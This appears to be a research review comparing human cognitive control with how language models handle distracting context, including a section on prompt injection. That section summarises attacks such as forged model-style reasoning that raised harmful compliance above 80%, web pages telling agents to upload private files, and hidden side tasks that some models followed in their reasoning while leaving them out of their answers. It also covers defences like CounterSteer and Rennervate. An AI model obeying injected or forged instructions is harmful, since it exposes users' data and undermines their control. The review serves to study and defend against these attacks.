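The 47 vision-language models averaged 85.2% accuracy on congruent trials and 56.7% on incongruent trials in the ordinary tasks, and 63.4% and 29.7% in the squared tasks. These congruency effects, about 29 and 34 points, are far larger than the few points people typically lose.

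In *Machine Psychophysics* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study with 108 models, the squared Stroop task works like the Stroop Squared task for people. The model has to choose the response word that names the target's ink colour. GPT-4o resolved the standard Stroop conflicts but had trouble with the squared ones.

Larger models did about equally well on congruent and incongruent trials of the standard tasks. On the squared tasks, small models performed at chance on both trial types, while larger ones were above chance on congruent trials and below chance on incongruent ones. Wang and colleagues compare this to the dip in accuracy when people have to respond quickly. They argue that it shows real conflict processing, because a model that relied on a shortcut would improve with size.

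But a shortcut could produce the dip. Suppose the target is RED in blue ink, and the options are BLUE in red ink, which is correct, and RED in blue ink, which looks identical to the target. On fully congruent trials, where word and ink agree throughout, the identical option is the correct one. A model that always chose the identical option would score 100% on these trials and 0% on fully incongruent ones, while a small model that could not compare the images reliably would stay at chance. The same shortcut is possible in the squared flanker task that Luo and colleagues describe, where the correct option has the target's flanking letter or number in its centre.

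The comparison with human timing is also imperfect. People recover from the dip when given more time on the same trial. Even the largest models did not fully recover on the squared tasks, so the apparent recovery comes from a different, easier task. The human curve also came from arrow flankers, whereas the models' flanker tasks included letters, which produced a dip in people only when the flankers appeared first.

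Parameter count is a poor stand-in for time because of these gaps and because, as noted earlier, a larger model may have learned different things. Depth within one model would be a closer equivalent. Researchers could estimate the model's preferred answer after each layer and see whether it moves towards the distractor before it moves towards the target.

### Longer reasoning about trivial questions

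Reasoning length is a better candidate because the same model can reason briefly or at length. Longer reasoning greatly improved accuracy on flanker strings, and some newer models handle overwritten values well after reasoning. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where longer reasoning does harm.

In their simplest task, they tell the model that it has, say, an apple and an orange, and ask how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2. They inserted one to five distractors between the description and the question, either numerical statements, such as probabilities, or pieces of Python code. There were 2,500 questions with each type of distractor.

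They varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled setup, they asked for different amounts of reasoning with phrases such as "think harder" and, for some models, a token limit. In the natural setup, each model answered every question five times, and they compared its shortest answers with its longest.

| Model | Numbers, controlled | Numbers, natural | Code, controlled | Code, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
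| Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90% | Fell similarly | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Fell less |
| OpenAI o3 | Stable | Fell slightly | Improved | Mixed |
| DeepSeek R1 | No comparable fall | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors | No clear change | No clear change |

In their written reasoning, models often identified the distractor, considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractor. They also tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, which helps on most problems.

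Familiar wording could also mislead the models. One question resembled the birthday paradox, a well-known probability puzzle, but only asked how many rooms there were. The models applied the puzzle's complicated solution. Adding distractors made o3 more accurate on this question, probably because they obscured its resemblance to the puzzle.

In a more realistic task, models predicted students' grades from study time, sleep, stress and other habits. Study time correlated at 0.73 with actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Giving it 8 or 16 examples with known grades largely corrected this, which suggests that longer reasoning is most harmful when the prompt contains little evidence about what is relevant.

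Longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests, including Shi and colleagues' word problems with irrelevant sentences. The harm in the fruit task may therefore occur only when a question is so easy that extra reasoning cannot improve the answer.

### Whether length causes the errors

A wrong answer may be long because the model was already confused. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) examined this problem in maths tests. In two models, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower for every additional 512 tokens of solution length. Accuracy also fell among solutions still running after about 2,000 tokens, because solutions that finish early are more often correct and were no longer in the group.

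The natural setup of Gema and colleagues avoids part of this problem by comparing answers to the same question, so harder questions can't make the long answers look worse. But an attempt could still become long after it goes wrong. DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30% is therefore weak evidence that length itself caused the fall, especially since there was no similar fall when the researchers requested more reasoning.

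The controlled setup is better evidence of cause and effect, but a request to "think harder" could suggest that an easy question has a hidden difficulty. Claude Opus 4 is the most convincing case because it became less accurate in both setups.

More reasoning can also leave errors unchanged. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested whether larger reasoning budgets reduce cognitive biases, as they should if written reasoning works like human deliberation. The results were evidence against that analogy. *LEAPS* (2026), which tested whether models can learn patterns and track changes in long prompts, found that a larger budget sometimes helped but was not enough to solve the tasks. Some models used up 16,000 tokens without giving an answer.

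### More reasoning about similar distractors

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models on 11 existing datasets covering document questions, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They gave the models each question alone or with a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a "hard negative", a distractor that a language model wrote for that question. They removed distractors that might help answer the question.

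Hard negatives usually lowered scores the most. They cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 84% to 33% on one set of document questions, but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition maths. The study's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and exaggerates the typical loss. That figure compares harmonic means, which a single very low score can pull down, and this model scored 0.8% on one tool-use test. The ordinary average of the model's 11 scores fell from 48% to 27%, a relative drop of 45%.

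The models wrote more and became less accurate as the distractor more closely resembled the question. Longer distractors did not make the output longer, so the extra reasoning was not simply a response to more text. The models may have been checking whether the similar material was relevant. Accuracy was also lower when the reasoning was longer, but this comparison, like others of long and short answers, does not show that longer reasoning caused the errors, because a confusing distractor could cause both.

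Letting models use retrievers and calculators improved their scores on clean prompts but lowered them on prompts with distractors. The researchers suggest that a wrong idea from a distractor carries over into later steps, and that the model then retrieves more irrelevant material.

Lee, Jo and colleagues tried to correct this through training. Reinforcement learning normally rewards a model for a correct final answer. Their method, Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), adds a reward when the model copies or paraphrases the helpful information into a marked part of its reasoning. A second model judges whether the first chose the right information. The table shows the harmonic mean of the scores with hard negatives.

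| Model | Untreated | Prompting | Fine-tuning on examples | Reward for answers | Reward for answers and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

With hard negatives, RARE consistently scored about 2 points higher than the answer reward alone. In the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from the answer reward. The study also reports a much larger gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents, from 35.7 to 55.5, but the 11 scores summarized as 55.5 have a harmonic mean of 44.7.

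During training with RARE, the share of reasoning that followed distractors fell. This drop is more informative than the final scores because it suggests that the models learned to use their reasoning differently. The method resembles amplification in human cognitive control, since it rewards finding the relevant material and gives no separate reward for rejecting the distractor.

### Irrelevant text that shortens reasoning

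Distractors unrelated to the question can instead make models write less. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before 400 olympiad-level maths problems. With the extract, all five models wrote less and solved fewer problems.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens with Shakespeare |
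|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |

The models whose reasoning shrank by the largest percentage also lost the most accuracy. But short reasoning is not always harmful. When an unrelated problem came earlier in the conversation, Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote 74% less on a set of graduate-level science questions, and its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. In a separate test, two of the models lost accuracy mostly on medium and hard maths problems.

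The models mainly did less checking. With the Shakespeare text, Qwen3-32B used about 12% fewer tokens to reach its first candidate answer and 36% fewer after that. To see whether the text caused this, the researchers removed the last 64 tokens from reasoning that was almost finished and let the model continue with or without the irrelevant text. Within the next 64 tokens, the model ended its reasoning 46% of the time with 16,000 irrelevant tokens and 21% of the time with none. It also gave the same partial solutions higher confidence scores when the irrelevant text was present.

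The reasoning mentioned Shakespeare only briefly, to dismiss it, whereas in the fruit task models kept returning to the distractor. However, written reasoning doesn't record everything that affects an answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* cites work showing that reasoning models mention the hints that changed their answers less than half the time.

Making the models think longer recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues added "Wait, let's check everything again" to finished reasoning. Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when the Shakespeare text stayed in the prompt and to 71.8% when they removed it, so the irrelevant text also made the checking less effective. Prompting for maximum effort raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points for Gemma and Qwen3.5 but lowered it by 2 points for gpt-oss-120b.

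Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on prompts with irrelevant text almost restored its normal reasoning length. But the accuracy loss caused by a 32,000-token extract fell only from 3.1 points to 2.3, and the loss caused by an equally long conversation rose from 5.4 points to 6.3. Shorter reasoning therefore explains at most part of the accuracy loss.

These are among the newest reasoning models in published tests of this kind. No equivalent results seem to exist for the leading models of late 2026, which may check their answers more reliably.

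### Whether effort rises with conflict

Models sometimes reason longer when conflict is higher. Similar distractors lengthened reasoning in *Lost in the Noise*, and Gema and colleagues found the same when they added distractors to the fruit questions. But reasoning models wrote as much about congruent flanker strings as about incongruent ones, and the Shakespeare text made them write less about every kind of maths problem. Reasoning length seems to depend more on how relevant or complicated the prompt looks than on how strongly two answers compete.

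Longer reasoning in models also differs from human control. People who detect conflict give more weight to the target, so the extra time usually helps, whereas a model can use its extra tokens on the distractor. Under the theory of the expected value of control, this is a poor use of effort because it takes more computation and makes success less likely. The theory could justify stopping early on a hard problem if further checking had no value, but checking again did help Gemma and Qwen3.5.

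These experiments changed several things at once, so they can't settle whether models respond to conflict itself. A better test would give a reasoning model the same question with a distractor that supports the right answer, a wrong answer, or neither, keeping the distractors equal in length and similarity to the question. If conflict raises effort, reasoning should be longest when the distractor supports a wrong answer. To test whether the model weighs reward against effort, researchers could also tell it how many points it earns for a correct answer and loses for each token. A model that weighs them as the theory describes would add reasoning mainly where it improves accuracy, and would add more when correct answers earn more points.

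## Context written by an attacker

The distractors discussed so far were either accidental or written by researchers to measure their average effect. An attacker can try many distractors and keep whichever one works, so the average drop in accuracy is a poor measure of the risk. The attacker may also want to do more harm than causing a wrong answer, such as getting a model that manages someone's email to reveal private files.

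The closest research on people concerns attentional capture, in which a distractor draws attention even though the person is trying to ignore it. Psychologists disagree about whether any conspicuous object can do this, or only one that resembles what the person is looking for. Both ideas help explain some attacks on models, but neither covers prompt injection, in which text from an outside source is disguised as an instruction the model should obey.

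### What captures people's attention

Theeuwes (1992), in *Perceptual selectivity for color and form*, asked eight people to find a green circle among green squares and report the direction of a line inside it. They took longer when one of the squares was red, even though they knew the target was always green. Another eight people did 1,728 trials each, and the red square kept slowing them. The delay seemed to shrink a little with practice, but not significantly. Theeuwes concluded that attention goes first to the most conspicuous object, whatever the person's goal.

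Folk, Remington and Johnston (1992), in *Involuntary covert orienting is contingent on attentional control settings*, reached a different conclusion in the same year. Shortly before the target appeared, they showed participants a cue in a different place from the target. A cue that appeared suddenly slowed people looking for a suddenly appearing target, but not people looking for a distinctive colour. Coloured cues slowed people more when they were looking for a colour. On this view, an object captures attention only if it has a property that matters to the current task.

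*Progress toward resolving the attentional capture debate*, a joint paper by researchers from several sides, describes a compromise in which conspicuous objects automatically produce a signal that could draw attention, but people can suppress the signal before it does. Theeuwes (2023) writes in *The Attentional Window, Search Difficulty and Search Modes* that the sides also agree that a distractor captures attention when the target stands out but the distractor stands out more.

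Researchers still disagree about why conspicuous distractors often do no harm when the target is hard to find. In *The Attentional Capture Debate* (2023), Theeuwes argues that people then inspect a few objects at a time and ignore everything outside that group, so they have nothing to suppress. In *A Critique of the Attentional Window Account of Capture Failures* (2023), Gaspelin, Egeth and Luck respond that people in many of these studies used the objects' features to guide their search, which they could not have done if they had attended to only a few objects at a time.

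Two recent experiments weaken the case that people suppress distractors. Duncan and Theeuwes (2026), in *Parallel or clump-wise serial?*, found that 40 people took about 93 milliseconds longer to search ten shapes than six, as they would if they inspected the shapes in groups. A distractor in a different colour made them slightly faster, perhaps because they could skip it. McDonald, Tay and Carson (2025), in *Re-examining electrophysiological evidence for proactive suppression of salient visual distractors*, found that an early brain response that other researchers had taken as a sign of suppression also appeared when people were searching for the coloured item. The response therefore probably reflects how conspicuous the item is. Neither result shows that people never suppress distractors.

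Resemblance to the goal is easier to apply to text than bright colour, which has no obvious counterpart there. A model working out an answer should be vulnerable to text that looks like an answer, and one that follows instructions should be vulnerable to text that looks like an instruction. Distractors in these experiments mostly delayed people, who still found the target, but a model that follows the wrong text may never return to its task.

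### Sentences selected because they cause errors

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for irrelevant text that makes models fail at maths. Their method, CatAttack, tried up to 20 alterations of each of 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 had solved. For 574 of them (35%), it found a version that V3 got wrong.

A search like this would find many errors even if the added text did nothing. If a model had an independent 2.2% chance of a mistake on every attempt, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 attempts would be

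1 − 0.978²⁰ ≈ 36%.

The stronger DeepSeek R1 gave answers marked wrong on 114 of the 574 altered problems. A manual check found that about 60% of those 114 problems still had the same meaning as the original, and that R1 was actually wrong on about 80% of that group. That leaves roughly 55 genuine failures, or about 10% of the 574.

The researchers then chose three sentences that did not depend on the problem and added them to 225 problems. The table shows how many times more often each model gave a wrong answer with these sentences than without them.

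| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| General advice about saving money | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| A fact about cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| A question suggesting a possible answer | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The last row gives the study's main result, a rise in R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%. But the 4.5% figure counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to an error, which gives the model three chances to fail. Three independent attempts with a 1.5% error rate would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. Unless the baseline also allowed three chances, the increase is weak evidence that the sentences made errors more likely.

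The separate figures are a fairer test, and they show at most a doubling of a small error rate. The fact about cats, which gave the attack its name, had no effect on R1, although according to the abstract it more than doubles the chance of an error. R1 made the most errors with the sentence that suggested an answer, as expected if text captures attention by resembling the goal. The other model made the most errors with the advice about money, so the pattern is not consistent.

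The attacker's sentences may do more to waste computation than to change answers. When they were added, R1's response was more than 1.5 times its original length in 28% of cases and more than four times in 4.8%. Some of this increase is presumably ordinary variation between attempts, but an attacker could use such sentences to raise the cost of running a model without changing its answers.

### Side tasks that draw reasoning away

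A more direct attack gives the model another task. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) added a second task to the prompt, with an instruction to prioritise it over the first. These side tasks ranged from simple arithmetic to logic puzzles and competition programming. In one scenario, a model judges two answers, and the person who wrote one of them hides a side task in it to influence the verdict.

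DeepSeek R1's accuracy on a broad set of exam questions fell from 89% to below 1% with every kind of side task, and also with ordinary injected commands that contained no puzzle. R1 probably failed these questions because it obeyed the added instruction, whether or not the side task was difficult.

Tests of tool use separate the two explanations better. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | No attack | Ordinary injected commands | Arithmetic | Programming | Logic puzzle |
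|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.3 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 53.5 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 49.8 | 46.2 | 38.4 | 9.2 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.4 | 56.6 | 52.7 | 40.2 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 | 55.4 | 43.6 | 36.3 | 38.6 |

Ordinary commands made little difference, but programming tasks, which are more demanding, lowered R1's score by about 41 points and the Qwen models' scores by 16 and 19. R1 also wrote about 4,000 tokens when given a programming task, compared with about 350 without an attack. Some models similarly kept returning to irrelevant numbers when asked only to count two fruits, but in this attack the prompt tells the model to work on the distraction.

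The small losses of Claude 3.7 Sonnet show that this weakness varies widely between models. Training can also reduce it. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on examples of difficult attacks, the models' scores on those attacks rose by more than 50 points. But they also found that some models followed the hidden instruction in their reasoning and left it out of their answer, so a user who reads only the answer could miss the attack.

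### Text that poses as an instruction

Prompt injection can work without a competing answer or a difficult puzzle. Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a web page, and the page contains a request to send a private file to a stranger. The model might be right to carry out the same request if it came from the user, so the request is an attack only because of who wrote it.

In a Stroop task, the person knows that the experimenter gives the instructions and that the word RED is part of the display, so the difficulty is in carrying out the instructions. A model, by contrast, receives the user's request, the web page and its own earlier reasoning as one sequence of tokens, and has to work out who wrote each part. It also can't ignore the page, because it needs the page to write the summary. A closer human comparison is an employee who receives an email forged to look like it came from their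 manager. The employee needs to check who sent the email, and concentrating harder on it wouldn't help.

Developers mark the parts of a prompt with tags that identify each speaker. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer the speaker mostly from how the text sounds rather than from the tags. To test this, they put the same passages of web text inside different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from a model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag.

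When Ye and colleagues applied the probes to real conversations, however, the results depended on the text's style. After they relabelled user text as tool output, the probes still gave it an average probability of 76–88% of being user text in four open models. Text in the style of a model's private reasoning also registered as reasoning, even when it was tagged as user text.

The researchers used this weakness to attack six OpenAI models. They added forged reasoning that imitated the model's own and justified a harmful request. The models had complied with at most 4% of the requests under ordinary attacks. With the forged reasoning, the three GPT-5 models complied with 17–52% and the other three with more than 80%.

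The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Attacks with absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time, and those with plausible ones 63%. Removing the characteristic style while keeping the argument reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%. These results make it unlikely that the attacks worked simply because their arguments were good.

The same method worked when the attack came from a web page. Ordinary hidden commands to upload a private file succeeded in 0–2% of attempts, except on gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded in 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised success to 56–70% across the models.

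In another 1,000 attempts, the researchers kept the command the same and varied the text around it. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probe scored the command as least like user text, and 70% of the time when it scored the command as most like user text. The researchers took this measurement before the model had written anything, so it could in principle serve as a warning.

This correlation does not prove that mistaking who is speaking causes a model to obey, because the surrounding text could also affect obedience in other ways. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tested the link by changing the internal signal for the speaker's role. The change affected whether one model followed injected instructions, but not whether another did. Role confusion is therefore a good explanation for some models but may be incomplete for others.

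Resemblance to the goal still helps explain why injection works, since a command in a web page has the same properties that make a user's request worth following. But people in Folk and colleagues' experiments could tell from the display which object was the target, while a model can't always tell from the wording of a request whether its writer had the authority to make it.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

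One defence is to train models to prioritise instructions according to an explicit ranking of their sources, a proposal Ye and colleagues credit to Wallace and colleagues (2024). The developer's instructions come first, then the user's. Text from tools and web pages ranks below both, and the model may use it as information but should not follow instructions in it.

The ranking has the same purpose as the task units in the 1990 network, which select the pathway that controls the response. The experimenter sets those units, so they always receive the right instruction. A model has to identify the source of each instruction before it can apply the ranking, and an attacker can forge text to mislead it about the source.

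The source of text can become unclear even without an attacker. Ye and colleagues found that text in a developer's instructions looked less like developer text to the probe the later it appeared in the prompt. Adding more developer tags had no effect. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is why long sets of instructions lose priority.

If models can't reliably identify the speaker, they may resist attacks mainly by recognising familiar ones. More training examples would help them resist those attacks, but Ye and colleagues point out that this has drawbacks. A model that learns to refuse suspicious uploads may also refuse ones its user wants, and a model that learns to reject text resembling its own reasoning may make less use of its real reasoning.

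### Detecting injected text

Attention Tracker is the defence closest to the ordinary idea of distraction. It monitors the model's attention and treats a shift from the original instruction to injected text as a sign of attack. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with classifiers that look for suspicious wording. Those classifiers can flag harmless text because it contains a word such as "ignore", and miss attacks that avoid such words.

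A model has to attend closely to a web page to summarise it, so a shift of attention to the page doesn't prove an attack. A detector's false-alarm rate matters as much as the share of attacks it catches. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but also flags 2% of harmless pages. In 100,000 pages, it would catch 95 attacks and raise 1,998 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 20 would be real.

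If a detector only blocks suspicious pages, attackers can also stop the model from doing its job by planting text that triggers the detector. Zhong and colleagues therefore designed Rennervate, which uses attention to score each token separately. It averages the scores of neighbouring tokens, removes the tokens that appear to belong to an injected instruction, and lets the model continue with the rest.

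Rennervate outperformed 15 other defences in tests on five models and six datasets, and Zhong and colleagues report that it also withstood attackers who adapted to it. It needs access to the model's attention weights, so an outside user could not add it to a closed model.

### Steering against injected instructions

Russinovich's CounterSteer weakens the influence of injected instructions without trying to detect them. He compared a model's internal values when it followed an embedded instruction with those when it resisted one, and took the average difference as a direction associated with obeying. CounterSteer then subtracts that direction from every token that came from a tool:

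h′ = ‖h‖ (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖.

Here h is the token's vector in one layer, d is the direction, σ scales d suitably, and α sets the strength of the change. The rest of the formula restores the vector's original length. The user's request is unchanged, and the information in the tool's output is still available to the model.

Russinovich kept a direction only if changing it also changed the model's behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the direction instead of subtracting it raised the success rate of attacks from 13.5% to 55.8%. Two other directions distinguished attacks from harmless text very well, so a detector could have used them, but changing them had no such effect. Conflict signals inside models can likewise exist without helping the model to adjust.

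CounterSteer lowered the success rates of new attacks on five open models from 21–100% to 0–17%. On AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents that use tools, attack success rates fell from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%. The models kept 93–100% of their normal performance on harmless tasks, with larger losses on some tasks that required reasoning about the altered text. Because CounterSteer changes all tool output, its drawback on harmless tasks is this loss of performance rather than false alarms.

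CounterSteer suppresses the signal that marks the distractor as an instruction and does not change how the model processes the target. Egner and Hirsch found that people instead strengthened their processing of the target after conflict. People also adjust control to recent conflict, whereas CounterSteer applies the same strength to every page. A fixed strength suits this problem because an attack may produce no conflict if the model treats the injected command as one from its user.

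CounterSteer works less well when an attacker changes only a detail, such as the recipient of an email, and not the model's choice of tool. In Russinovich's tests, the decision to use the attacker's detail could be detected only as the model wrote that detail, after CounterSteer had acted. CounterSteer also does not address cases where the user tells the model to follow the instructions in a document, and someone has to decide how far that permission goes.

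### Attackers who adapt

A defence can look much stronger against a fixed set of attacks than against an attacker who studies it. None of 2,052 replayed attacks from an earlier contest got past CounterSteer, but contestants had written them for other systems. When an automated attacker adapted to CounterSteer, it succeeded 17.5% and 18.8% of the time on the two models that Russinovich tested most thoroughly, compared with 67% and 73% without the defence.

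Attackers who knew the exact direction and could compute how each change to their text affected the model succeeded in at most 2 of 52 cases. The tasks differed, but since more knowledge should not make an attacker weaker, the low figure may also reflect a poor method of attack. It should not count as an upper limit on the risk.

The newest closed models in these studies belong to the GPT-5 family, and Russinovich tested only open models. The attack success rates therefore don't apply to the leading models of late 2026, which may resist the same attacks better. Good scores on known attacks would not be enough to show that these newer models are safe. Ye and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues (2025) in which people who could adapt their attacks reached success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores.

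## Removing distractors, repeating the goal and training on noise

CounterSteer leaves the distractor in the prompt and weakens its influence inside the model. Most users can't change a model's internals, but they can delete the irrelevant parts of the prompt or restate the question after them. Developers can also train a model on distracting text. People can do roughly similar things by selecting what to attend to from the outset, holding a goal in mind, and practising.

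### Filtering the prompt

Psychologists contrast early selection, which prevents a distractor from interfering, with late correction, which deals with a conflict that has already arisen. *Tempering Proactive Cognitive Control by Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* describes early selection as keeping task-relevant information active so that it biases behaviour towards the goal. This reduces interference but usually doesn't eliminate it, whereas a filter on a prompt deletes text outright.

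*System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023) separates filtering from answering. A model first rewrites the prompt without the parts that might mislead it. In a separate call, the same model answers using only the rewritten prompt.

In one of their examples, Mary has 3 times as much candy as Megan and then adds 10 more pieces. Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. The problem is to find how many pieces of candy Mary has if Megan has 5. The first two rows of the table show what LLaMA-2-70B-chat did, and the last row shows a hypothetical filter that deletes too much.

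| Text the model sees when it answers | Result |
|---|---|
| The whole problem | 328, because Max's 1,000 books get into the equation |
| The problem without Max | 3 × 5 + 10 = 25, which is correct |
| The problem without Max or Megan's 5 pieces | 3 × (unknown) + 10, which has no numerical answer |

A filter could plausibly make the last mistake, since the question is about Mary's candy and not Megan's. The real filter nearly made it when it restated the question separately as only "How many pieces of candy does Mary have in total?" The answer was still correct because the filter had also copied the original question, which included Megan's 5 pieces, into the context.

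Filtering helped most on trivia questions to which the researchers had added a user's tentative opinion about the answer. Accuracy rose from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% the model reached without any opinion in the prompt. Instructing the model to give an unbiased answer, without filtering, raised accuracy to 71.7%. On Shi and colleagues' word problems with an on-topic distractor, filtering raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%, while telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently improve accuracy.

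The filter also removes helpful text, such as a correct guess from the user. The unfiltered model did better with a correct guess than with no guess, and filtering took this advantage away. Giving the model both the original prompt and the filtered version would protect against lost information, but accuracy on the trivia questions was then only 74.5%. Weston and Sukhbaatar conclude that attention has to be "hard (sharp) not soft" to avoid irrelevant text. That seems too strong, because accuracy with both prompts was still about 12 points higher than with no filter.

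Filtering takes a lot of extra computation when most of the prompt is relevant. If 900 of 1,000 tokens are worth keeping, the model reads 1,000 tokens, writes 900 and reads those 900 again before it starts answering. Writing is the slow part because a model reads a prompt in parallel but writes one token at a time. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest having the model list only the parts to leave out. This would also reduce copying errors, such as cutting off the end of a long poem.

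It is unclear how well such a filter handles distractors that its instructions don't describe. The researchers told the model to remove the user's opinions from the trivia questions and unrelated sentences from the word problems. The filter is also the same model that the distractor misleads, so it may misjudge the same sentences in both steps.

### Newer filters and what they delete

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) outlines a filter for long documents. Software splits the text into chunks and retrieves those that best match the question in wording and meaning. The model then quotes the relevant passages instead of rewriting them, and a new, short call contains only the quotations and the question.

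The same paper recommends reporting the filter's recall, the share of cases in which it keeps the needed passage, separately from the accuracy of the final answers. The reason is easy to see from

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × g,

where r is the recall, a is the accuracy when the passage survives, and g is the accuracy when it doesn't. With r = 0.90, a = 0.95 and g = 0.10, the final accuracy is 86.5%. A model that scores 88% on the unfiltered text would be better off without this filter, even though the filter makes it more accurate whenever the needed passage survives.

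A filter can also improve performance just by shortening the prompt, whether or not it recognises distractors. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) started with prompts of about 131,000 tokens and removed either hard (more misleading) distractors or random ones. Until the prompts were down to 47,000 tokens, both methods improved performance by almost the same amount. At that length, hard distractors made up roughly 40% of the distracting text when they had been targeted and 60% when removal was random. Most of the gain therefore came from shortening the prompt. A developer testing whether a filter recognises distractors should compare it with random deletion of the same amount of text.

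Severe compression can greatly reduce accuracy on clean prompts. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, tested LLMLingua, which uses a small language model to delete tokens that it rates as unimportant. When LLMLingua cut prompts to about a third of their original length, Qwen2.5-3B's average accuracy on seven sets of exam and maths questions fell from 66.9% to 14.9%. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, Qwen scored 14.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Average accuracy was 67.4% when they added the shortened text after the full prompt instead of replacing the prompt with it.

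### Proactive and reactive control

*The variable nature of cognitive control* (Braver, 2012) distinguishes two ways in which people keep to a goal. In proactive control, they keep the goal active before any distractor appears. In reactive control, they bring it back to mind when something calls for it, such as a colour word printed in ink of a different colour. Someone who has to buy groceries after work can think about the errand all afternoon, or forget it until they notice the shopping list in the car.

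Proactive control takes up working memory and makes people less sensitive to unexpected information that turns out to matter. Reactive control leaves working memory free, but it fails when nothing reminds the person of the goal or when a distractor captures their attention first. According to *Inducing Proactive Control Shifts in the AX-CPT*, proactive control is often more effective but depends on valid advance cues. People also switch between the two. In a memory task described in *Neural Mechanisms of Interference Control in Working Memory*, people who expected interference showed more control-related brain activity before the test item, while people who did not expect it showed more afterwards.

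A model doesn't have to store its instruction, because the instruction stays in the prompt, but restating it later can still help for a reason that has no human counterpart. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) point out that information flows only forwards through the prompt, so if the answer options come before the question, the model processes them without access to the question. Repeating the prompt lets the model process the options again with the question already in context.

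Leviathan and colleagues repeated the whole prompt in 70 combinations of models and tests. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 and fell significantly in none. Their significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would have produced only about seven significant differences, some of them losses. Gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, as the explanation predicts. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help. The largest gain was on a task full of distractors, finding the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%.

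When the models reasoned step by step, repetition improved results in only 5 of 28 tests and worsened them in 1. Reasoning often begins by restating the question anyway. Since the strongest current models usually reason before answering, repetition probably helps them less.

Repeating the whole prompt also repeats its distractors, so it is a poor match for proactive control. Restating only the question would be a closer match. Leviathan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaier that tested this and found no gain.

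Full repetition doubles the memory a model needs for the prompt and quadruples the work of comparing tokens with one another. Widjaja and colleagues reduced both by repeating only the 15% of tokens that were hardest for the model to predict. On Qwen2.5-3B, this gave an average accuracy of 68.3%, compared with 68.5% for full repetition and 66.9% for no repetition, and used about 60% of the memory of full repetition. Full repetition lowered the MMLU score from 62.5% to 60.3%, while partial repetition raised it to 63.2%. But a token can be hard to predict because it is irrelevant, so in the apple problem, the brother's age might be among the first things repeated.

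### Reminders during a task

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) tested whether models still follow formatting instructions, such as writing in capitals or ending with a given phrase, while also doing another task. Adding five maths problems lowered compliance from 86–89% to 67–72% in three models. Mittal then put the instruction under a prominent heading and added a final sentence telling the model to remember it, and compliance rose to 93–100%.

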